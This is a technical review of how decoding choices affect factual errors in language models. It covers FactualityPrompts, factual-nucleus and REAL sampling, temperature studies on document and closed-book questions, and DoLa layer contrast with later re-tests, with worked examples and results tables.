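The benchmark has 8,000 true and 8,000 false opening sentences, each about ten tokens long. They come from a fact-checking dataset whose claims Wikipedia either supports or refutes. Five base models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, continued each opening. Lee and colleagues then dropped every generated sentence that lacked a named entity or contained a first-person pronoun or a question mark, reasoning that such sentences probably stated no checkable fact.

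They scored the rest in two ways. The entity error is the share of named entities in the text that don't appear in the Wikipedia article belonging to the prompt. The entailment ratio is the share of generated text that a classifier judged to follow from the most relevant sentences of that article. Text that the article neither supports nor contradicts counts as a failure. For the true openings, the results were:

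| Model size | Entity error, top-p 0.9 | Entity error, greedy | Entailed, top-p 0.9 | Entailed, greedy | Greedy texts ending in repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 59.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 15.9% |

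With top-p, fewer than 1% of texts ended in repetition at any model size. Given a prompt stating that shortness of breath is a symptom of lung cancer, greedy decoding produced an estimate of the year's new cases and then repeated that sentence until the text ended. Top-p produced a varied paragraph that called oxygen masks one of the more popular treatments for the disease.

The gap in entity error between the two decoders changes little with model size. It is 15 points for the smallest model and about 12.5 for the three largest in the table. Because larger models make fewer errors overall, the gap is a larger share of their total. Greedy decoding removed 24% of the smallest model's entity errors and 37% of the largest model's.

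The errors that remained under greedy decoding were mostly of two types. In some, the model replaced one entity with a similar one. For example, it attributed Nicholas Sparks's *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar novels for young adults. In others, it invented details, such as that the actor Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so reducing randomness would not have prevented either type.

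### Does the entity score punish variety?

A single Wikipedia article leaves out most true things about its subject. If a continuation mentions three entities, all in the article, adding two correct ones that are not in it raises its entity error from 0 to 40%. Sampled text strays from the topic more, so this should inflate its measured error more. One top-p continuation about Michael Jordan brought up a betting company's survey of which players people search for on Valentine's Day. The company's name would count as an error whether or not the survey existed.

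The score can also miss falsehoods. A greedy continuation about the film *What's Eating Gilbert Grape* repeatedly stated that it was shot in Endora, Iowa, a fictional town. An article that gave Endora as the film's setting would contain both names, so the entity error would be zero.

Lee and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements of 200 continuations. The correlation between entity error and factuality was −0.77 for one expert, a member of the research team, and −0.46 for the majority vote of the expert and two paid annotators. This doesn't settle the question about variety, because the annotators could mark a text as factual only if they found support for it in Wikipedia, so they too marked true statements missing from Wikipedia as non-factual.

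Repetition is easier to rule out as the main cause of greedy decoding's better scores. Greedy decoding could in principle have scored better just by repeating itself, because a loop introduces no new names and the article entails a text that merely repeats a true opening. But between the smallest and the largest model, repetition fell by nearly three-quarters, while the gap in entity error fell by only a sixth. Repeating a false opening does not count as entailment, yet with false openings the largest model's entailment ratio was still 2.7 times as high under greedy decoding as under top-p, the same as with true openings.

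The two decoders also write about different things, which complicates the comparison. Part of the 12-point gap must come from cases like the hypothetical Washington model, where a random draw replaces the right city with a wrong one. Another part comes from the choice of subject, since greedy decoding tends to stay with common facts that the model has learned well. FactualityPrompts cannot separate the two, so 12 points is better read as an upper estimate of the error that random draws added on facts the models would otherwise have got right.

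### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" are not yet false, and many openings would have been fine in their place, but by then very few continuations are true. Their factual-nucleus sampling is top-p with a threshold that shrinks as the sentence goes on:

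$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token in its sentence, $p$ the starting threshold, $\lambda$ the rate of decay and $\omega$ a floor. After a full stop, $t$ goes back to 1. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the thresholds are:

| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 and later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
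| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

When the threshold is at its floor of 0.3, the decoder always picks the top token if that token has a probability of at least 0.3, because it reaches the threshold alone.

The first invented Washington model gives Olympia 0.50, Seattle 0.30, Spokane 0.15 and Tacoma 0.05. In "The capital of Washington State is Olympia", the city is the seventh word. If each word is one token, the threshold at that position is 0.48. Olympia's probability alone reaches it, so the sentence is always true. If the model instead begins with the city, as in "Olympia is the capital of Washington State", and gives the four cities the same probabilities, the threshold is 0.90. Three cities can then be sampled, and the sentence is false 47% of the time. The rule therefore relies on facts coming late in sentences. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025),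 in *REAL Sampling*, point out that this may not hold in some languages or in computer code.

For the 1.3-billion-parameter model and true openings, Lee and colleagues added the parts of the rule one at a time:

| Decoder | Entity error | Entailed | Diversity | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| With decay (λ = 0.9) | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
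| With decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With decay, reset and floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| With decay, reset and floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same opening. Greedy decoding produces the same text ten times, so it can hardly score above 0.10, even if that text never repeats a sequence. The paper's statement that factual-nucleus sampling is eleven times as diverse as greedy decoding mostly reflects this limit.

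The reset removed two-thirds of the repetition but barely changed the entity error, which is further evidence that loops had not lowered the error. With the floor at 0.3, the rule achieved about four-fifths of greedy decoding's reduction in entity error but lost more than a third of top-p's diversity. With the floor at 0.7, it achieved half of the reduction and lost about a tenth of the diversity.

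Lowering the fixed threshold in top-p sampling also reduces randomness and is simpler than factual-nucleus sampling. Lee and colleagues tried top-p thresholds down to 0.3 and found that factual-nucleus sampling produced fewer entity errors than top-p at any given level of diversity.

Changing the model's probabilities reduced errors more than any of these changes to decoding. The researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia, put the article's title before every sentence, and left the first half of each sentence out of the training loss to concentrate training on the part where the facts usually are. With ordinary top-p at 0.9, the 530-billion-parameter model's entity error then fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, below the original model's error with greedy decoding. Factual-nucleus sampling reduced it further, to 14.5%. Extra training on Wikipedia without these changes did not help the smaller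 model on which they tested it. Some of the gain may come from text that keeps closer to the article, which the entity score rewards, but the comparison suggests that top-p sampling did not cause most of the errors in the text it produced.

### Lowering the threshold where an error is likely

A word's position in the sentence is only a rough guide to where random sampling is likely to cause factual errors. The spread of the model's probabilities is another possible guide, but on its own it may not distinguish a missing fact from a free choice of wording. After "The film's screenwriter was", a model may spread its probability over many names because it hasn't learned the right one. At the start of a new sentence, it may spread its probability just as widely because many words would fit.

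Chang and colleagues tell them apart by comparing models of different sizes. If the uncertainty is due to ignorance, a larger model should have less of it. If it belongs to the language, every size should have about the same amount. They therefore estimate how the entropy at a given point would continue to fall as models grew, and extrapolate to a model of infinite size. Subtracting that limit from the actual model's entropy gives the residual entropy, $d$, which is the part attributable to ignorance. The decoder then uses top-p with the threshold

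$$p = e^{-d/T}$$

where $T$ is a setting that trades accuracy for variety and is separate from the sampling temperature.

The distribution over the four Washington cities has an entropy of 1.14 (in natural-log units). A perfect model would be certain of the capital, so $d$ is also 1.14. With $T = 1$, the threshold is 0.32, and the decoder keeps only Olympia. If the same four probabilities belonged to four equally acceptable sentence openings, and even a perfect model were as uncertain as this one, $d$ would be 0, the threshold would be 1, and the decoder would keep all four. A rule that used only the four probabilities could not distinguish the two cases.

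Chang and colleagues proved that with $T = 1$ this threshold excludes every false token if the residual entropy is exact and the true tokens rank highest, in the right proportions. Because of the second condition, the method can fix only the errors that any truncation can fix. If Seattle has probability 0.50 and Olympia 0.30, the entropy and the threshold are unchanged, and the decoder writes Seattle every time. For an unknown birthday with 365 equally likely dates, the threshold is 1/365, so the decoder settles on one date and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

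The first condition is also impractical to meet, because running a whole family of models at every token would be slow. A small model of 70 million parameters predicts the curve instead. It was trained on the entropies of seven models from the open Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. A model that small can't store how many screenwriters a given film had, but it can learn that uncertainty is normal at the beginning of a clause and suspicious where a name should follow. Using it added about 11% to generation time.

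On FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling had fewer errors than top-p and the other truncation methods at every level of diversity. It also worked well with two other model families, still using Pythia's predictions. Factual-nucleus sampling had fewer errors than top-p in this comparison when diversity was low. However, these results again rely on entity error and entailment scores, so they share the weaknesses of those measures.

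Human judgments supported REAL sampling less strongly. Paid workers with internet access compared continuations of 100 true openings. They rated REAL sampling more factual than top-p at 0.6 in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, with the rest tied. This difference was not statistically significant, though their overall preference for REAL sampling was. The two workers who rated each text agreed only modestly about its factuality, with a correlation of 0.37, so the comparison could have missed a real improvement of moderate size. Adding contrastive decoding, which also uses a second model to change the ranking of the tokens, made the advantage in factuality significant.

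### Temperature and documents

All of these experiments had base models continue a sentence, but most people now ask post-trained models questions, often with documents attached. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test of temperature in that setting, covering 35 models with public weights, from 1 to 480 billion parameters. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so every answer was known in advance and none could have been in a model's training data. Some questions were about people or things the documents didn't mention, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

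Roig ran each model eight times at temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and, where the model allowed it, 128,000 and 200,000. This made 90 configurations, including repeats of some models on different hardware.

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | One of the three higher temperatures best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding facts in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
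| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |

Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models, but the table doesn't support this. Of the four temperatures tested, zero was best at avoiding fabrication in 42 of 90 configurations. If temperature made no difference, zero would have been best in about 22. The other three temperatures were best in 48 configurations combined, an average of 16 each.

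But a quarter may be the wrong standard too. If fabrication rises steadily with temperature in half of the models and falls steadily in the other half, temperatures 0 and 1.0 will each win half of the time and the middle settings will never win. Temperature 0 would then win 45 of the 90 configurations, close to the 42 it did win, without being better on average. So the fabrication count is compatible with either a clear advantage for temperature 0 or no advantage. For overall accuracy, its 54 wins are above both standards, but not far above 45, and the 90 configurations are not independent because the same models appear several times.

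The sizes of the differences are more informative. With 32,000-token inputs, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and at 200,000 tokens the gap was mostly smaller. This gap is between the best and worst of four settings, whichever those were, so the average advantage of temperature 0 must be smaller than the gap, although Roig later describes the 2 points as the advantage of temperature 0. For scale, two identical servers running the same model at temperature 0 differed by 2.4 points in how often the model fabricated an answer.

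A few models were much more sensitive to temperature than the rest. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, was right 42.7% of the time at its best temperature and 33.9% at 1.0. Accuracy differed far more between models, from 25% for the worst to 97% for the best.

Temperature 0 had one consistent drawback. On long inputs, some models kept generating text until they hit the length limit, just as base models loop under greedy decoding.

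| Model and input length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.1% | 10.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

With 32,000-token inputs, most models hardly ever gave endless answers at any temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B with long documents, though, endless answers caused a 12-point loss, which is more than a low temperature could plausibly gain.

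### Questions without documents

The answer to a question about a document is in the prompt, and copying it leaves little room for chance. One would expect temperature to matter more when a model has to rely on what it has learned. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested this with conversations about law, medicine, research papers and programming. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the source and checked that it said what the model claimed. (In the programming tasks, the judge looked for invented packages and functions.)

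| Model | Temperature | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 0 | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 60.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1 | 69.4% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 46.1% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 25.2% | 59.6% |

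The figures are rates of unsupported claims, or of faulty responses for programming. They change by up to five points within a subject, in no consistent direction, and by less than half a point on average. Each figure for the first three subjects is based on at most 1,500 claims, so noise could hide an effect of about a point, but not one as large as the 12 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment. By contrast, letting Claude Opus 4.5 search the web cut its average from 60.0% to 30.2%.

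These questions were meant to be hard, and many of the false claims concern details that the model probably never learned. As with the unknown birthday, sampling again produces a different invented detail. On the research questions alone, Fan and colleagues found that 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims misdescribed the cited source, while 39% had a faulty reference. A model can often recall that a paper exists without having learned its contents.

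Lowering the temperature also does not fix errors caused by false information in the prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in descriptions of patients and counted how often models accepted or elaborated on them. The preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks*, reports 5,400 responses from six models under three conditions. Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce the error rate, while an instruction designed to prevent the error lowered it from 66% to 44%. These results would be expected if the planted detail had already made the false continuation the most probable one, since a lower temperature only favors the most probable continuation more strongly, while an instruction can change which continuation that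 is.

### Studies that found larger effects

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict all this. It reports that accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and every set of questions. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

The study used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could fall but hardly rise. On the invented test with equal numbers of Olympia-led and Seattle-led questions, greedy decoding and pure sampling scored the same. Removing the questions that greedy decoding got wrong leaves only the Olympia-led ones, on which pure sampling lowers accuracy from 100% to 70%. The study therefore measures how easily randomness turns a right answer into a wrong one. It can't show the effect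 on overall accuracy, because it left out the questions on which a random draw might have helped.

The difference between small and large models is still informative, since the selection was the same for both. It agrees with *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), in which most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older and fairly small model, whose answers' similarity to the reference fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

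One study, *Grounded Optimization* (2026), instead found fewer errors at a higher temperature. When OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, a detector found an average of 2.48 errors per document at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The totals imply only 25 documents per setting, and the standard deviations were larger than the averages. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.68 with so few documents, and the paper advises caution.

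### Why temperature often matters so little

The effect of temperature depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Suppose the most probable claim in answer to a question has probability $q$, and greedy decoding always produces it. If that claim is true, going from pure sampling to greedy decoding raises the chance of a right answer from $q$ to 1, a gain of $1-q$. If it is false, the true claim has at most the remaining $1-q$, and that is the most greedy decoding can lose. Over a whole test, therefore,

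$$|\text{accuracy}_{\text{greedy}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{sampling}}| \;\le\; \text{average of } (1-q)$$

If the model's most probable claims have an average probability of 0.95, switching off random sampling can change accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The change is usually smaller, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Post-training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, as the drop in entropy after instruction training showed. This can explain why chatbots barely react to temperature while Lee and colleagues' base models reacted strongly. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring factual errors at several temperatures in the same model before and after post-training. The two groups of experiments also used different tasks, since the base models continued prose freely while the chatbots answered questions.

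Concentrating probability on one answer makes a false answer as stable as a true one. Huang and colleagues found that when post-trained models first gave a confident wrong answer, they repeated the same false entity in 82% to 86% of new draws at temperatures up to 0.5. A low temperature can do little about these errors.

The bound also implies that temperature should still matter on questions where a post-trained model remains unsure. Gekhman and colleagues' hard-to-guess questions were of this kind, and greedy decoding gained about 8 points on them, far more than in the tests with documents.

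Small chances of error also add up in long answers. If a biography makes 30 claims and the model gives the true version of each a probability of 0.95, pure sampling will get 1.5 claims wrong on average, with a 79% chance of at least one error. Greedy decoding would get all 30 right.

The bound doesn't cover temperatures above 1, because it compares only pure sampling with greedy decoding. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.95 and a thousand wrong ones share the other 0.05 equally. At temperature 2, the decoder takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The right token's square root is 0.97, and each wrong token's is 0.007, but the thousand wrong ones add up to 7.07. The right token's probability therefore falls to 12%, a drop of 83 percentage points, whereas lowering the temperature from 1 could have raised it by at most 5. Truncation prevents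 most of this damage if it removes the wrong tokens before temperature is applied, but decoders usually apply temperature first.

### What users of hosted models can still change

A developer can use any decoder, including REAL sampling, with a model whose weights are public. Companies that run models on their own servers offer at most temperature, top-p and top-k, and have been withdrawing these settings.

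| Model | Control over sampling |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | Temperature fixed at the default |
| Google Gemini 3 | Temperature adjustable, but Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 |
| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google's interface ignores temperature, top-p and top-k |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | Temperature adjustable; Fan and colleagues ran it at 0 and 1 |
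| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings |

The information on GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Fan and colleagues, who had to work within these limits in early 2026. Google advises keeping Gemini 3 at its default temperature because, it says, the model's reasoning is optimised for that setting and a lower temperature may give worse results, especially in mathematics. If so, following the old rule of setting the temperature to zero for factual work means running such a model outside the conditions its developers prepared it for.

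Losing these controls probably reduces accuracy only slightly when a frontier model answers from documents. It reduces accuracy more when a model must recall obscure facts unaided, where greedy decoding has had its largest measured benefit on short answers. A developer who can't turn off the randomness in that case can still ask the question several times and take the most common answer.

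## Contrasting the model's layers

Temperature and truncation do not change the model's ranking of tokens, and a decoder that does change it needs further information. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", proposed getting this information from the model itself by comparing the final layer's prediction with one from an earlier layer. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can use it only where the weights are public.

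### Predictions from an unfinished computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in the main experiments, has 32. Each layer adds to a vector of numbers called the hidden state, and after the last layer a fixed final step converts the hidden state into logits. Applying that final step and a softmax to the hidden state after an earlier layer, such as layer 16, gives a full next-token distribution, roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. Researchers call this technique early exit, or the logit lens when they use it to inspect a model.

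Chuang and colleagues illustrate their idea with the capital of Washington. In their example, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer because it is a plausible continuation, while the probability of "Olympia" grows in the upper layers. They suggest that the lower layers mostly supply plausible wording and the upper layers add facts.

Some of their measurements fit this. When LLaMA-7B predicted the tokens of news text, they looked for the layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's. That layer was in the upper half of the model for 59% of the tokens in names, but for only 22% of the other tokens. Predictions of names were apparently still changing in the later layers.

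### How DoLa picks a token

For each token, DoLa first chooses an early layer to compare with the last one. It measures how far apart their distributions are by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the final distribution, $Q$ the early one and $R$ their average, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{R(v)} + \tfrac12 \sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{R(v)}$$

The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. DoLa searches a range of layers, such as the upper half of the model, and picks the one with the largest divergence. The user has to find the best range beforehand by trying each one on similar questions.

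DoLa then scores each token by its final log probability minus its early log probability, and applies a softmax to the scores. This is the same as dividing each final probability by the early one and rescaling. Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 0.45 and Olympia 0.35, and no other token has more than 0.04.

| | Seattle | Olympia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final layer | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Early layer | 0.40 | 0.02 |
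| Final divided by early | 1.125 | 17.5 |
| After the contrast | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Greedy decoding would output Seattle, but DoLa outputs Olympia. If the early layer instead gives both cities 0.01, the ratios are 45 and 35, and the contrast gives Seattle 0.56 and Olympia 0.44. Seattle stays ahead because dividing both cities' final probabilities by the same number doesn't change their order.

DoLa scores a token by how much its probability grows from an earlier layer to the final one, whether or not the token is correct. If Olympia's probability had risen from 0.40 to 0.45 and Seattle's from 0.02 to 0.35, DoLa would have replaced the correct answer, Olympia, with Seattle.

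Division also favours absurd tokens. One that has grown from a billionth to a millionth has a ratio of 1,000 and would beat Olympia. DoLa therefore keeps only tokens whose final probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's:

$$P(v) \ge \alpha \max_w P(w)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value that Chuang and colleagues used, the threshold in the example is 0.045, so only the two cities remain. This plausibility cut-off comes from an earlier method that contrasts two separate models. It also prevents the contrast from changing easy choices. If the top token has a probability above 10/11 (about 0.91), the others together have less than a tenth of that, so none can reach the threshold and the top token is chosen whatever the early layer contains.

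The last component is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Chuang and colleagues added it because the contrast made the models more likely to repeat sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested four base models from Meta's LLaMA family on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice form of the test, the model scores the answers it is given. MC1 is the share of questions on which the right answer scores highest. For questions with several right and wrong answers, MC2 is the share of the probability that goes to the right ones. In the open-ended form, the model writes its own answer, and a version of GPT-3 trained for the task judges whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. "I have no comment", which the prompt suggests for uncertain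 cases, counts as truthful but uninformative.

All figures are percentages, first for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful and informative | False | "I have no comment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 69.6 → 57.9 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.2 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
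| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 37.5 → 43.6 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 49.8 → 45.7 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. False answers became less common in three of the models but more common in the 33-billion-parameter model, whose combined score still rose because it declined to answer far less often. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was signed, that model answered 4 July 1776 under greedy decoding and the correct 2 August with DoLa. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment under greedy decoding but said with DoLa that red shoes make it harder to hide.

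DoLa raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR, a benchmark in which the model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options. It slowed generation by 1% to 8%, but other groups later measured slowdowns of 16% and 24% on other hardware and models.

One of the paper's own checks fits its explanation badly. Chuang and colleagues tried always using layer 0, the state before the first layer, instead of choosing a layer for each token. That state depends only on the latest token, so it contains nothing about the question. LLaMA-7B still scored 61.7 on MC2, compared with 63.8 for the full method, so most of the gain on that measure evidently did not require finding the point at which facts emerge.

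### Points for long answers

The usual score for a candidate answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. These are negative, so the sum penalizes long answers. DoLa's raw scores are logarithms of ratios, which are positive for any token whose probability has grown. Chuang and colleagues summed these raw scores, without the final softmax, only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the right answer has eight tokens and a false one has four, and every token in both has a final probability of 0.50 and an early probability of 0.25. The ordinary scores are −5.5 for the right answer and −2.8 for the false one, so the false one ranks higher. DoLa's raw scores are +5.5 and +2.8, which reverses the ranking. The contrast between layers is the same for every token, so it gives no information about which answer is true. The right answer ranks higher under DoLa only because it has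 more tokens, each of which adds about 0.69 to its score.

Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax because scores were higher without it, a choice they disclosed in an appendix. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 score was 52.2 instead of 63.8, which halves the gain.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, re-tested DoLa on ten models with the softmax restored. (The paper's abstract mentions up to 36 models, but that number refers to two other methods.) They also tried a version of ordinary scoring with a deliberate length bonus. They shifted the final layer's logits so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and summed them over the answer. This involves no early layer at all. The MC2 scores, in percent, were:

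| Model | Ordinary | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Ordinary with length bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 41 | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43 | 44 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 49 | 63 | 65 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37 | 53 | 60 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 48 | 63 | 64 |
| OLMo 7B | 40 | 40 | 61 | 52 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58 | 51 | 65 | 66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52 | 54 | 47 | 62 |
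| Llama 3 70B | 58 | 56 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63 | 46 | 57 | 68 |

(The ordinary scores of three models differ between the paper's tables. The largest difference is for Qwen 2 7B, where a detailed table has 49. That figure exactly matches one of the model's DoLa scores elsewhere and is probably a copying slip.)

In nine of the ten models, the length bonus alone beat DoLa without the softmax or came within two points of it. Right answers in TruthfulQA must therefore tend to be longer than wrong ones. With the softmax, DoLa improved only LLaMA 7B and Pythia by more than two points. On FACTOR, Pythia's accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, while LLaMA 7B gained about four points and no other model gained much more than one.

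These figures depend on the settings. Da Silva and colleagues chose the range of layers and the cut-off that gave each model its best MC1 score, which should favour DoLa. LLaMA 7B reached 52 only with the cut-off disabled. At the published value of 0.1, its MC2 score was 44 and its MC1 score was no better than with ordinary decoding. Qwen 2 72B fell from 63 to 46 at a cut-off of 0.5, but only to 60 at 0.1. The 17-point loss is therefore an extreme case, although the model did worse with DoLa at every setting.

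The cut-off is probably so strict here because the model is scoring sentences it did not write, and a single unexpected word can fall below the threshold and ruin the whole answer's score. When the model writes its own text, the cut-off removes candidates that it would rarely have chosen. This is one reason why multiple-choice scores are doubtful evidence of how DoLa affects generated text. The re-test did not cover generated text because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 service that the judge needed.

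### Early layers that contain little about the answer

Da Silva and colleagues also found that the probabilities of true and false answers both stayed low through most of the layers, then began to rise at the same layer. This matches the second Washington calculation, in which both cities start at 0.01 and the contrast changes nothing. In OLMo, whose developers published intermediate versions of the model, the pattern was already present after 100 billion tokens of training.

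DoLa's rule for choosing a layer makes this worse. Suppose it can choose between the two early layers from the Washington example. If we treat all tokens other than the two cities as one, the layer with 0.40 and 0.02 has a divergence of 0.14 from the final layer, and the layer with 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.38. DoLa picks the layer with the larger divergence, which can't help, even though the other would have produced the right answer. The layer least like the final one will often be one that has hardly begun to form an answer.

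Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *PruneCD* that with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model, DoLa consistently chose the lowest layer it was allowed to use, which was layer 16 in the upper half and layer 0 in the lower half. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) reported in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* that DoLa chose layer 16 in over 80% of cases with LLaMA-7B.

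Yu and colleagues then measured how much information the chosen layer contained. Across 1,000 trivia questions, the early distribution had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final one. A uniform distribution over Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76, so the early distribution was almost uniform. Dividing the final probabilities by nearly equal numbers and rescaling barely changes them, so DoLa's contrast had almost no effect.

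### More answers, some of them false

DoLa nevertheless changed this model's answers on TruthfulQA. The share of informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, and the share of false answers rose from 11.1% to 20.9%. As with LLaMA-33B, the model declined to answer fewer questions and made more false claims.

If the contrast did almost nothing, something else must have caused the change, and the repetition penalty is an obvious candidate. The prompt contains the words "I have no comment", and common text-generation software also applies the penalty to words in the prompt, which makes them less likely in the answer. However, Yu and colleagues measured the flat early distributions on trivia questions, and the contrast may be stronger on TruthfulQA. Greedy decoding with the same penalty would show how much of the change comes from contrasting the layers.

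Plain recall is a clearer test, because the answer is a name or a date and a model gains little by declining less often. DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 67.0% to 67.3% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.3% on Natural Questions.

### Successors to DoLa

Several later methods still use the model's own layers but no longer select a single early one. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the way each candidate token's probability changes over many layers. The method rescales the token's probabilities at those layers to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low if the probability appears suddenly and high if it is steady. The decoder then multiplies each token's final probability by $e^{-\lambda H}$, where $H$ is this entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

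Suppose Seattle's probability over four layers is 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.45, and Olympia's is 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.35. The entropy across layers is 1.39 for Seattle and 0.87 for Olympia. With $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted weights are 0.113 for Seattle and 0.147 for Olympia, so Olympia ranks first. If both probabilities grow in the same proportion across layers, their entropies are equal and Seattle still ranks first, as it does with DoLa.

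With the chat version of Llama 2 7B, this method raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 39.4% to 61.2%, and the share of "I have no comment" replies fell from 20.3% to 5.5%. False answers also fell, from 41.6% to 33.3%, so fewer refusals can't explain the whole improvement. But the multiple-choice scores rose by less than one point, and they should have improved more if the method had made the model much better at telling true claims from false ones. The gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were about two points each. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented the method for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found practically no gain on either.

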